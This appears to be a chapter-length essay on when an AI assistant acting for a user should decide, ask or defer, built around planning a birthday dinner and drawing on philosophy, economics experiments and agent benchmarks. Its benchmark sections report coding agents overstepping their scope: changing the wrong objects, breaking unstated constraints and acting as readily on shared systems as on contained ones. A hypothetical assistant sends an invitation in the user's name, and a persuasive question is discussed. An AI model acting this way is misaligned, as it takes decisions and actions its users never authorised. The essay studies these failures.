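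These rules are for people and organisations, and an AI program isn't an agent in the legal sense. They are still a good guide to choosing the restaurant, the photographs and the flowers, but they help less with whether the evening should be quiet or noisy. One reasonable person might think that whoever organises a dinner has to decide this, and another might think it is the one thing the daughter would surely want to decide. A court can ask which reading is more reasonable, but the law doesn't explain why she would want to decide.

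### Why people keep choices that someone else could make as well

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave three reasons for wanting an outcome to depend on one's own choice, first in his lecture "The Significance of Choice" and later in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

Choice has *instrumental* value when it is a good way to get what you will like. A diner who orders from the menu is more likely to enjoy the meal than one who gets whatever the kitchen sends out. This value depends on how well the person chooses. Someone who doesn't know the cuisine may enjoy the meal more if a friend orders for her.

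The *representative* value of choice comes from what a choice expresses about the person who makes it. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself because it should reflect his own feelings and thoughts about her. He also wants to choose the pictures for his walls, even if an expert might choose better ones.

Finally, choice has *symbolic* value where people generally expect adults to decide for themselves. In a society where most people choose whom to marry, a man whose parents choose for him may feel that everyone regards him as incompetent, even if his parents have found him an excellent wife.

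A good prediction can replace only the first of these. Suppose the assistant finds a recent e-mail in which the daughter wonders whether the quarrel with her uncle has gone on long enough. It concludes that she would invite him and sends the invitation in her name. Suppose the conclusion is right, and she would have written to him herself on Thursday.

She has still lost something. After years of silence, the uncle will take the invitation as a gesture of reconciliation from her. If he rings and asks what made her write, she will have to lie or tell him that she didn't. Her father may also be hurt that a program decided whether he would see his brother again. Even a perfect prediction of her choice wouldn't have prevented this, because she still wouldn't have made the choice herself.

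The assistant could still draft the invitation and let her change it, send it or delete it. If she reads it and sends it, the gesture is hers, much as a speech belongs to the politician who decides to give it.

Designers of recommendation systems have begun to sort choices in a similar way. In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) suggest that a task is easier to delegate when the user can state her preferences in advance, when someone can check the result objectively, and when mistakes do little harm or can be reversed. Reordering the usual printer paper meets all three conditions. They rate a dress for a summer wedding as low-stakes, but they still expect the wearer to choose it. These are the judgments of five researchers at Spotify, who collected no data on what people want to delegate.

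They also consider a birthday present for a sister hard to delegate, because the buyer can't specify it and an agent can't verify that it is right. Both difficulties concern the instrumental value of choice, so a good enough model of the sister's taste would remove them. Scanlon's account implies that many people would still want to choose the present themselves. The two equal tables differ from the present on all three counts. The daughter would only be picking one, which expresses nothing about her, and nobody would think less of her if the assistant did it.

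### Paying to stay in control

If people value control itself, they should be willing to give something up for it. Economists have tested this with real money.

In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening put participants into pairs. One member of each pair, the principal, started with the right to choose a project for both of them. The projects paid different amounts, which neither player could see at first, and the two players did best under different projects. Each could spend money to raise their chance of finding out what the projects paid. Before either did so, the principal could keep the right to choose or hand it to the other player.

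Principals would sometimes have earned more on average by handing over the right to decide, partly because the other player had a stronger reason to search once he was in charge. Many principals kept the right anyway. Players in control also tended to put in more effort than was profitable, and many players without control put in too little.

This doesn't prove that the principals enjoyed being in charge, because they may have miscalculated, disliked the risk or expected the other player to be lazy. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), by Björn Bartling, Fehr and Herz, reports an experiment designed to deal with these explanations.

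In the first part, a participant chose how much effort she would make if she kept control. She also named the lowest effort from the other player at which she would hand control over. More effort raised the chance of success, so each answer amounted to a lottery with known odds and prizes. At the minimum she named, she should have been roughly indifferent between keeping control and handing it over.

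In the second part, she priced each of the two lotteries, this time with no control attached to either. If she had cared only about money in the first part, the two prices should have been the same. On average, though, participants valued the lottery from giving up control about 17 per cent more than the one from keeping it. For example, she might price the first lottery at £11.70 and the second at £10. She had treated them as equally good when the second came with control, so the control must have been worth about £1.70 to her.

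This design is clever because risk aversion should affect the price of a lottery in both parts. But it depends on participants pricing lotteries consistently, and people are often bad at naming prices, as Lichtenstein and Slovic found with their bets. The projects were also abstract, and the other player was a stranger with interests of his own. People may mind an assistant less because it has no stake in the menu, or more because it is a program. No one should apply the 17 per cent figure to a birthday dinner, but the experiment counts against the idea that people want control only because it gets them better results.

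### What people say they would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on delegating to AI, taken by 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, from travel and household management to mental health. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area, which produced 2,601 ratings.

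The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Sixteen per cent of the answers were "none", 15 per cent were "the entire amount", and the rest were in between. People wanted to hand over the most in travel and communication and the least in mental health and emotional support.

Trust was the strongest predictor. Each extra point of trust in the AI agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with almost half a point more delegation. People also wanted to delegate more if they had used AI for the task before, expected to save money or wanted the AI to take the lead. Wanting the AI to take the lead explains little, because it is so close to wanting to delegate more. People who worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less.

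After controlling for other factors, including trust and the area of life, Wheeler and colleagues found that people were not clearly more likely to keep tasks that affected their identity or the people they cared about. Scanlon's account might lead us to expect that they would be. But if people trust AI less with emotional matters because such matters are personal, much of that effect would appear in the model as an effect of trust.

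The survey questions also covered whole tasks, not the choices within them. Someone could want an AI to do "the entire amount" of booking a holiday and still expect to decide whether to share a room with her sister. Similarly, the daughter handed over the whole dinner, but that doesn't mean she handed over decisions about the uncle.

People who wanted at least some help also described how the AI should give it. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many of them favoured "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a person stays involved or keeps the final say. For example, one wanted the AI to find times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Of the 2,156 answers that the researchers could classify, 66 per cent asked for help or collaboration, 48 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task, and some asked for both. Only 8.8 per cent explicitly kept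 a right to review, approve or override what the AI did.

That low figure is hard to interpret, because the question didn't ask who should have the final say. Some people who left it out may have been happy to give it up, while others may have assumed the AI would check with them before spending their money. The daughter's request is ambiguous in the same way.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked people separately which AI adviser they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. The researchers measured the values of 121 people and built three advisers for each person. One recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another matched only the recommendation, and the third matched only the reasons. Participants read the advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas, then made both choices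 for each of six new tasks, such as responding to an apology, donating to charity and screening job candidates. They could answer "none of them" to either question.

Participants refused all three advisers in 12 per cent of the choices about whom to consult and 38 per cent of the choices about whom to let act for them. The tasks were the same in both cases, and one adviser always shared their values and their likely decision. So sharing a person's values isn't enough to get permission to act for them.

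The participants hadn't seen how the advisers would handle the new tasks, so some may have refused because they doubted the advisers' competence. In the other 62 per cent of cases, people said they would let an adviser act, even on personal matters. The tasks were hypothetical, so the real figure could be lower. But an assistant that assumed everyone wants to keep every personal decision would be wrong about many people.

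### Agents that guess which object the user meant

Surveys can show which choices people want to hand over. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies which choices agents make themselves when an instruction doesn't settle them. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers maintaining software and the systems it runs on, where agents delete old files, restart services and change settings that other people rely on.

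The benchmark has 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. Every task has one intended safe action, and the surroundings stay the same while the instruction varies in three ways:

- how clearly it states the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely it identifies the object to act on (four levels)
- whether it places the work somewhere contained or on a shared system where a mistake would affect others (two levels)

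That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. A precise version might name the project branch to delete, while a vague one might refer to "the old one" when several branches would fit. A program then compares the system before and after the run and records a boundary violation if the agent changed the wrong object or did something broader than the task required.

The paper's abstract reports violations in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of "runs", but these are percentages of only the runs in which the agent acted. The table's figures are much lower because they are percentages of all runs.

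| Agent and model | Safe success | Boundary violation | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 |

In the last row, for example, the agent acted in about 48 per cent of runs, and 32.6 is 67.8 per cent of that. The lower figures are useful for crediting an agent that stops and asks, and the higher ones for showing how little the user can rely on an action the agent has taken. Every agent in the table went wrong more often than it completed a task safely.

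Vagueness about the object reduced safety the most. When the instruction identified the object exactly, agents that acted did so safely 68 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the vaguest descriptions. Vagueness about the action mattered less, presumably because an agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what she wants done to it.

The possible harm made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64 per cent when it described a shared one. A careful human agent would treat the system being shared as a strong reason to check first.

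How often an agent asked the user questions depended on both the model and the software around it. DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex software as in OpenCode, possibly because Codex makes it easier for the model to ask.

Ji and colleagues switched off the confirmations that users would often see, and two of the three models are small, so these results aren't accident rates for ordinary use. The benchmark also accepts only one safe action per task, though an agent may sometimes have had a defensible alternative.

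Another limit is that the user in these tasks has always decided which object they mean but hasn't said so. If an agent deletes the right branch by guessing, the program records a safe success. That scoring is fair for a branch, but it would also pass an agent that guessed correctly about the uncle.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to stay within what the user has authorised. OpenAI's Model Spec says that an assistant working on its own should have a scope that it and the user both understand, covering which smaller goals it may pursue and which costs and side effects are acceptable. Claude's constitution relies more on judgement. It asks Claude to keep to what it has been asked and authorised to do, to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives, and to avoid actions they would prohibit if asked. It also recommends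 particular caution just before a destructive action, when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay.

If the daughter and the assistant agree on a scope, she can know in advance that the assistant will choose the restaurant and consult her about the guests. This works well for choices that one of them has thought of, but if neither thinks of the photographs, the scope won't mention them.

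The assistant can handle such cases without a list by asking itself what she would prohibit, because it can recognise that she would object to the clause about photographs. But its answer is a prediction, and it has to ask the right question. If it asks only whether she would object to her uncle's presence, it may correctly predict that she wouldn't and send the invitation. It would also need to ask whether she would object to the assistant making that decision for her, which she probably would.

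The results from UnderSpecBench suggest that models don't reliably stay within scope yet, at least in the configurations that Ji and colleagues tested.

### Signs that a choice is reserved

When the user hasn't said whether she is handing over a choice or keeping it, the assistant has to judge from the choice itself. She is more likely to have kept it if it affects her relationships, her identity or other people's rights, commits her money, or can't be undone. Each of these signs can mislead.

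The choice about the uncle affects a relationship, but people sometimes hand over a choice precisely because it could damage one. The daughter may want the assistant to draw up the seating plan so that no aunt can accuse her of favouritism. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher found some support for this strategy in a 2012 experiment in which one player could split money unfairly or let another player decide. When the second player chose the unfair split, those who lost out mostly punished that player rather than the one who had delegated the decision. Asking the daughter to approve the seating plan would defeat her purpose in handing it over.

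An assistant has good reason to leave a choice to the user if it expresses who they are and they haven't already made it. For example, it can leave the words of a toast to the daughter giving it, since her father will want to hear what she thinks of him. A committed vegetarian's diet may also be central to who he is, but he settled that question years ago and would find it odd to be asked whether he wants the steak.

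The size of a payment can be a poor guide to whether the user should make the decision herself. The £900 bill at the end of the evening is probably the largest payment the assistant will make, but she owes it, so there is nothing left to decide. A £10 donation to a political party in her father's name would be her decision, or perhaps his, even though she would never notice the money was gone.

When a choice affects other people's rights, that is a reliable sign that the assistant shouldn't decide alone, but it may still ask the wrong person. Suppose the slideshow includes a photograph of a former colleague in hospital. The assistant asks the daughter, who says, "Yes, lovely, use it." She can speak for her own wishes, but the colleague may not want forty people to see the picture, and she can't consent for him.

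An assistant should usually check with the user before doing something that can't be undone. Inviting the uncle is an example, because withdrawing the invitation would be worse than never sending it. Paying the deposit looks similar if the restaurant won't refund it. But waiting can be irreversible too. If the daughter is on a flight until Friday night and the restaurant gives the table away at five o'clock, she loses the table for good unless the assistant pays the deposit, which would lose her £100 at most.

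## When and how to raise an undecided choice during a task

If the daughter's flight lands at four o'clock on Friday instead, the assistant has an hour to ask her about the deposit before the restaurant gives the table away. She will probably be queuing for passport control and may not welcome the message. The assistant has to weigh how useful her answer would be against the trouble of asking her for it then.

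### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Researchers call a system *mixed-initiative* if either the person or the program may take the next step. In "Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces" (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft worked out when the program should take that step. His program, LookOut, read a user's e-mail and could fill in a calendar appointment when a message seemed to propose a meeting, but it could never determine with certainty whether the user wanted this.

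Suppose the aunt writes that she will arrive on the 13th, and the assistant wonders whether to book her a hotel room. Let *p* be the probability that the daughter wants it to. If she does, booking leaves her better off by *a* than doing nothing would. If she doesn't, perhaps because the aunt is staying with a cousin, booking leaves her worse off by *b*. The expected gain from booking is:

*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*

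The assistant should book only if this is more than zero, which means:

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3 because the hotel gives no refunds, the threshold is 0.75. If the hotel allows free cancellation and *b* is only 0.25, the threshold falls to 0.2.

The assistant can also ask. Suppose asking is worth 0.6 if the daughter wants the room, since she gets it but has to answer a message first, and −0.1 if she doesn't. Its expected value is then 0.6*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.7*p* − 0.1. With the non-refundable room, the three options compare like this:

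| Chance that she wants the room | Do nothing | Ask | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.03 | −2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.46 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.57 | 0.8 |

Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, and better than booking when *p* is below 2.9/3.3, or about 0.88. So the assistant should still ask when *p* is 80 per cent, even though booking would be better than doing nothing.

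How much a message disrupts her also depends on what she is doing. If she is in a job interview and an interruption would subtract another half a point, asking immediately isn't the best option at any value of *p*. The assistant should then either book if *p* is above 0.75 and otherwise do nothing, or wait an hour and ask when she comes out.

Nobody knows these values to one decimal place, so the rule is mainly useful for identifying which factors matter. It can also mislead an assistant that counts only results. The invitation to the uncle is a reserved choice, so the daughter may lose something even if the assistant guesses correctly. In that case *a* is negative, and no probability of guessing correctly is high enough to justify acting. If the assistant sets *a* to 1 because the right people would be at the table, it will decide for her as soon as it is sure enough of her answer.

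### What a question is worth

Horvitz's rule deals with a goal that the user either has or doesn't have. To compare different questions, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* uses a formula for the *value of information*, the improvement a person can expect from learning something before acting:

V(*q* | *h*) = E[ max E(*U*(*y*) | *h*, *q*, *o*) ] − max E(*U*(*y*) | *h*)

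Here *h* is the conversation so far, *q* is a question, *o* is the user's reply and *U*(*y*) is how much she values an outcome *y*. Each "max" picks the outcome with the highest expected value, and the outer E averages over the replies she might give. A question is worth the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect without asking.

The earlier estimate gave a 60 per cent chance that the daughter would rate the supper 9 and the party 4, and a 40 per cent chance of the reverse. If the assistant doesn't ask her, its best option is the supper, with an expected rating of 7. If she could say for certain which she would prefer, the assistant could always arrange an evening she rates 9, so asking would raise the expected rating by 2. If she gives a hurried answer that is right 70 per cent of the time, following it gives an expected rating of 0.7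 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5, which is 0.5 higher than without asking.

If she would say "Oh, something nice" whichever evening she would enjoy more, her answer doesn't change the assistant's estimates. The two halves of the formula are then equal, and the question is worth nothing. Asking leaves her slightly worse off, because she has to read the message. Asking her about the deposit is equally useless if she doesn't know the restaurant's rules, although asking the restaurant is worth a good deal. Asking her about the two equal tables is worthless for a different reason, which is that she can answer but no answer would get her a better table.

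The exception is that the question about the evening might set her thinking about her father's other birthdays, and by the next morning she might have a view. The formula can include this effect, because its first half assumes that the assistant has asked. But it would count persuasion in the same way. Suppose the assistant writes, "Wouldn't it be lovely to have all his old colleagues there?", and she warms to the idea until she would rate the party 9. The expected rating rises from 7 to 9, just as if she had told the assistant something it didn't know. A question can therefore have a high value because it informed the assistant, helped the daughter think or talked her into something.

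The researchers avoided this problem by studying cases where the answer already existed. They removed some of the details from detailed descriptions of photographs and had an assistant question a simulated user who knew the full description. They trained the assistant by rewarding it for each detail it recovered. With one question per missing detail, it recovered 78 per cent of the missing details, compared with 28 per cent before training. Without questions, it recovered about 14 per cent both before and after training, so the improvement came from its questions rather than its guesses.

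They then tried both versions on 76 people in a preregistered study, meaning they had filed its plan beforehand. Each person did six rounds, 456 in all. In each round, participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image that would match it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. With the trained version, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per round, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. The trained version's questions were about 21 words longer, but its images matched the photographs slightly better. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the conversation improved the match by 0.016 with the trained version and 0.009 with the untrained one.

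The participants could check the photograph whenever they didn't know an answer. This makes the study good evidence about questions like "Who's coming?" but very weak evidence about questions like "What sort of evening should it be?" The researchers acknowledge that people often delegate work while their preferences are still uncertain or changing. In simulations where the trained assistant could decide when to stop asking questions, it asked too few and recovered fewer details.

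### Questions that people can answer

Whether someone can answer a question depends partly on its wording. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with 500 software bug reports. They had GPT-5 remove some information from each report, then had GPT-5 and a smaller model write questions about what was missing. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't.

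Answerable questions tended to ask for something the person could see, copy or do. A user can say which version of Python she has, send a ten-line script that shows the fault, or run a test and paste in the output. She can't say which version would be "optimal" or what would happen if somebody reorganised the code, and she would struggle to describe her program's whole architecture.

In the dinner example, too, the daughter may not know what accessibility standard the restaurant should meet, but she knows whether her father managed the two steps at her cousin's wedding. She may not be able to answer if the assistant asks what atmosphere she wants, but asking which of his recent birthdays he enjoyed most gives her something to remember, which may help her decide.

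Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained a small model to ask relevant, answerable questions and tested it on 250 of the shortened reports. A coding agent fixed 22.4 per cent of the faults without any questions and 41.6 per cent with the full reports. With the small model's questions, three per report on average, it fixed 36.8 per cent. With GPT-5's questions, about five per report, it fixed 35.6 per cent. The difference is only three faults, but the small model asked 41 per cent fewer questions.

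When the researchers left answerability out of the training, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4 per cent. Asking questions that nobody could answer was hardly better than asking nothing, and it would have wasted a real user's time. Even after the full training, fewer than four in ten of the model's questions counted as answerable. However, another language model judged this from the contents of the original report. The person who wrote the report might have known more than she included, or might not have understood the question.

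### Early and late questions

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different stages of a task. They took 84 tasks that each lacked some information and ran them more than 6,000 times with four models. The agents couldn't ask questions, but a message gave them the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the task's usual number of steps, in words like "By the way, I should have mentioned". The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for two kinds of task.

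| Task and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools: the goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Using software tools: an input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Repairing code: the goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Repairing code: an input | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

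In the tasks with software tools, information about the goal helped a lot at the start and hardly at all by the middle. Late information about an input may have hurt the agents using software tools, but late answers still helped those repairing code. The table therefore doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points mean little. A third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, was so hard for the agents that the results showed little pattern.

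Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by how much work already depends on the missing information. If *C* is the share of the steps so far that depend on it, then the answer keeps at most this much of its original value:

value now ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*)

Suppose the assistant has taken ten steps towards the dinner, and six of them, including booking the room and writing the invitations, depend on what sort of evening it will be. At most 40 per cent of the value of asking is then left. The formula assumes that nobody can undo a step, which is about right for invitations that forty people have read but too strict for a room with free cancellation.

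Newer models also did better when they asked first. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. A language model plays the client and answers questions from a complete list of requirements. Normally the agent can ask any number of questions before it builds the software without further help.

Li and colleagues also tested two of the smaller models in a version that let them keep asking questions while they wrote the code. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49 to 26 per cent, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39 to 13 per cent. Both models also answered fewer questions about the requirements correctly afterwards, even though they'd had more chances to ask. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. The agents may also have put off asking because they could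 do it later.

Neither study shows that people can give good answers early. In the timing experiment, the researchers supplied the correct answers, and in SWE-Clar the client's requirements never change. Li and colleagues also examined the original conversations between clients and freelancers. On average, 69 per cent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. Some clients may not have known what they wanted until they saw the software, like the users who need to see a screen layout first.

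This is a problem when the daughter hasn't yet formed a preference, because the assistant needs her answer before it books a room, but she may need to see some rooms before she can answer. Showing her photographs of two rooms before booking either might solve this, but asking her earlier would not.

### How often agents ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask questions whenever they wanted. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43 per cent of the way through and Claude halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer tasks, 3 per cent against 11 per cent. These models are now several generations old, so their rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

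*AM-Bench* tests more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks that come in versions with different information missing. The agents asked for clarification in 32 per cent of runs when the goal was missing and in 16 per cent when they lacked some context, such as which file to use. When a constraint was missing, they asked in only 5 per cent of runs and finished the work in 78 per cent, breaking the unstated constraint every time they finished.

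This pattern makes sense because an agent soon notices a missing goal but can keep working without noticing a missing constraint. Tacit assumptions are also easy to miss. A request for a dinner looks complete even if it doesn't mention stairs, so an assistant that asks only when it gets stuck will book the upstairs room without checking.

No one answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so the researchers could only estimate how much answers would have helped. They assumed that an agent that asked would have done as well as it did with full instructions. On that assumption, success would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when a constraint was missing. How often agents asked also depended on the software around the model. They asked in 27 per cent of runs with one of the four programs tested and in 9 to 11 per cent with the others,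 so a low rate isn't necessarily due to the model.

SWE-Clar's instructions tell agents to ask about important details, so the benchmark measures how thoroughly they ask rather than how readily. It tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. They could ask as many questions as they liked, but on average they stopped when the client had fully explained only 34 to 54 per cent of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The best, GPT-6 Astra, failed 33 of the 100 tasks. Two of the models also tried the tasks without a client, and both did much better when they could ask questions. Luna completed 6 per cent of tasks without asking questions, 49 per cent with them and 75 per cent when given the complete requirements. Flash's figures were 5, 39 and 71 per cent.

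### Approving without reading

Users already get a different kind of question very often, so these results may not mean that assistants should simply ask more. Coding agents commonly stop for permission before they run a command or change a file, and Anthropic has reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of these prompts. The worry is *approval fatigue*, in which people who have approved many prompts start approving them without reading them.

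A 93 per cent approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve prompts without reading them. If 93 per cent of the commands were harmless, careful users would approve that share too. A researcher could test whether users read the prompts by adding some requests that nobody should approve and counting how many get approved.

A prompt protects only the people who read it. Suppose seven actions in every hundred are mistakes, each prompt takes 20 seconds to read, and stopping a mistake saves ten minutes. Reading all hundred prompts takes about 33 minutes and saves 70. Someone who glances at each for five seconds spends only about eight minutes, but if she misses a command that deletes her father's photographs, that loss outweighs the 25 minutes she saved by skimming. An assistant can help by not asking about harmless actions and by making serious requests look different from the rest.

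A permission prompt also isn't a good way to raise an undecided choice. If the assistant asks, "May I book the Bell for the 14th?", the daughter may say yes because the Bell sounds fine, without having compared a quiet supper with a party. She may not realise that her answer settles which one it will be, so her approval of the booking doesn't show that she decided what sort of evening to have.

### Choosing how to ask

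An open question is best for the guest list. Asking the daughter "Who's coming?" would be quicker and clearer than offering her three possible lists. An open question also works for deciding whether to invite the uncle, provided it doesn't lean either way: "Your uncle isn't on the list. Do you want to invite him, or leave things as they are?" The assistant shouldn't add a recommendation or a default to that message, or treat a week of silence as an answer.

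When a user planning an evening for her father hasn't decided what sort of evening she wants, an open question is a poor way to find out, because she has no answer ready. A few options would help more if they differed in kind, such as a supper at home, a small private room and a hall with speeches. If the assistant offered three quiet restaurants, she wouldn't see that she had a choice about the sort of evening. The assistant should send the options before it books anything, describe them in equal detail and make it easy to say "none of these", since people can come to prefer whatever they see first. She might then realize that she likes the supper but wishes someone would thank her father in public, which she wouldn't have learned from an open question or a permission prompt.

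A draft gives her more to react to, but it covers only one possibility. It is useful for the wording of the invitation, where she can cross out a sentence she dislikes. It is also one of the few ways to reveal an unstated assumption, provided it includes the dull details. If a plan reads "7 p.m., first-floor dining room, 18 steps, no lift", she will object at once, but if it reads "a charming room above the bar", she probably won't notice the problem. A finished plan may come too early if she hasn't decided what sort of evening she wants, because it can be hard to imagine a party while correcting the menu for a supper.

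The assistant can also act first and tell her afterwards, if she can still change the result. This suits the aunt's hotel room when cancellation is free, because a mistake would do little harm, which lowers Horvitz's threshold for acting. The notice should say what the assistant chose and until when she can undo it: "I've booked your aunt a room for the 13th. You can cancel free of charge until the 11th." A weekly summary that she reads on the 12th would come too late. The assistant should also tell her about the deposit, though that notice informs her of a rule rather than asking her to review a preference. The choice between the two equal tables needs at most a line in the final report.

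Defaults are riskier when the user hasn't formed a view. If the assistant books the small room and tells her she can change it, she may keep it because changing it is a nuisance or because she assumes the assistant had a reason for choosing it. If it costs nothing, the assistant can instead hold both the small room and the hall for a few days while she thinks.

The assistant should wait to ask about the menu, because she has put that choice off on purpose. It still needs to know what it is waiting for and how long it can wait. The kitchen wants the menu by the 10th, so the assistant could ask her when the last guest replies or on the 8th, whichever comes first. It can include other small questions in the same message, as long as nothing it does before then depends on the answers. If half the guests still haven't replied by the 8th, it can ask the kitchen for more time before asking her.
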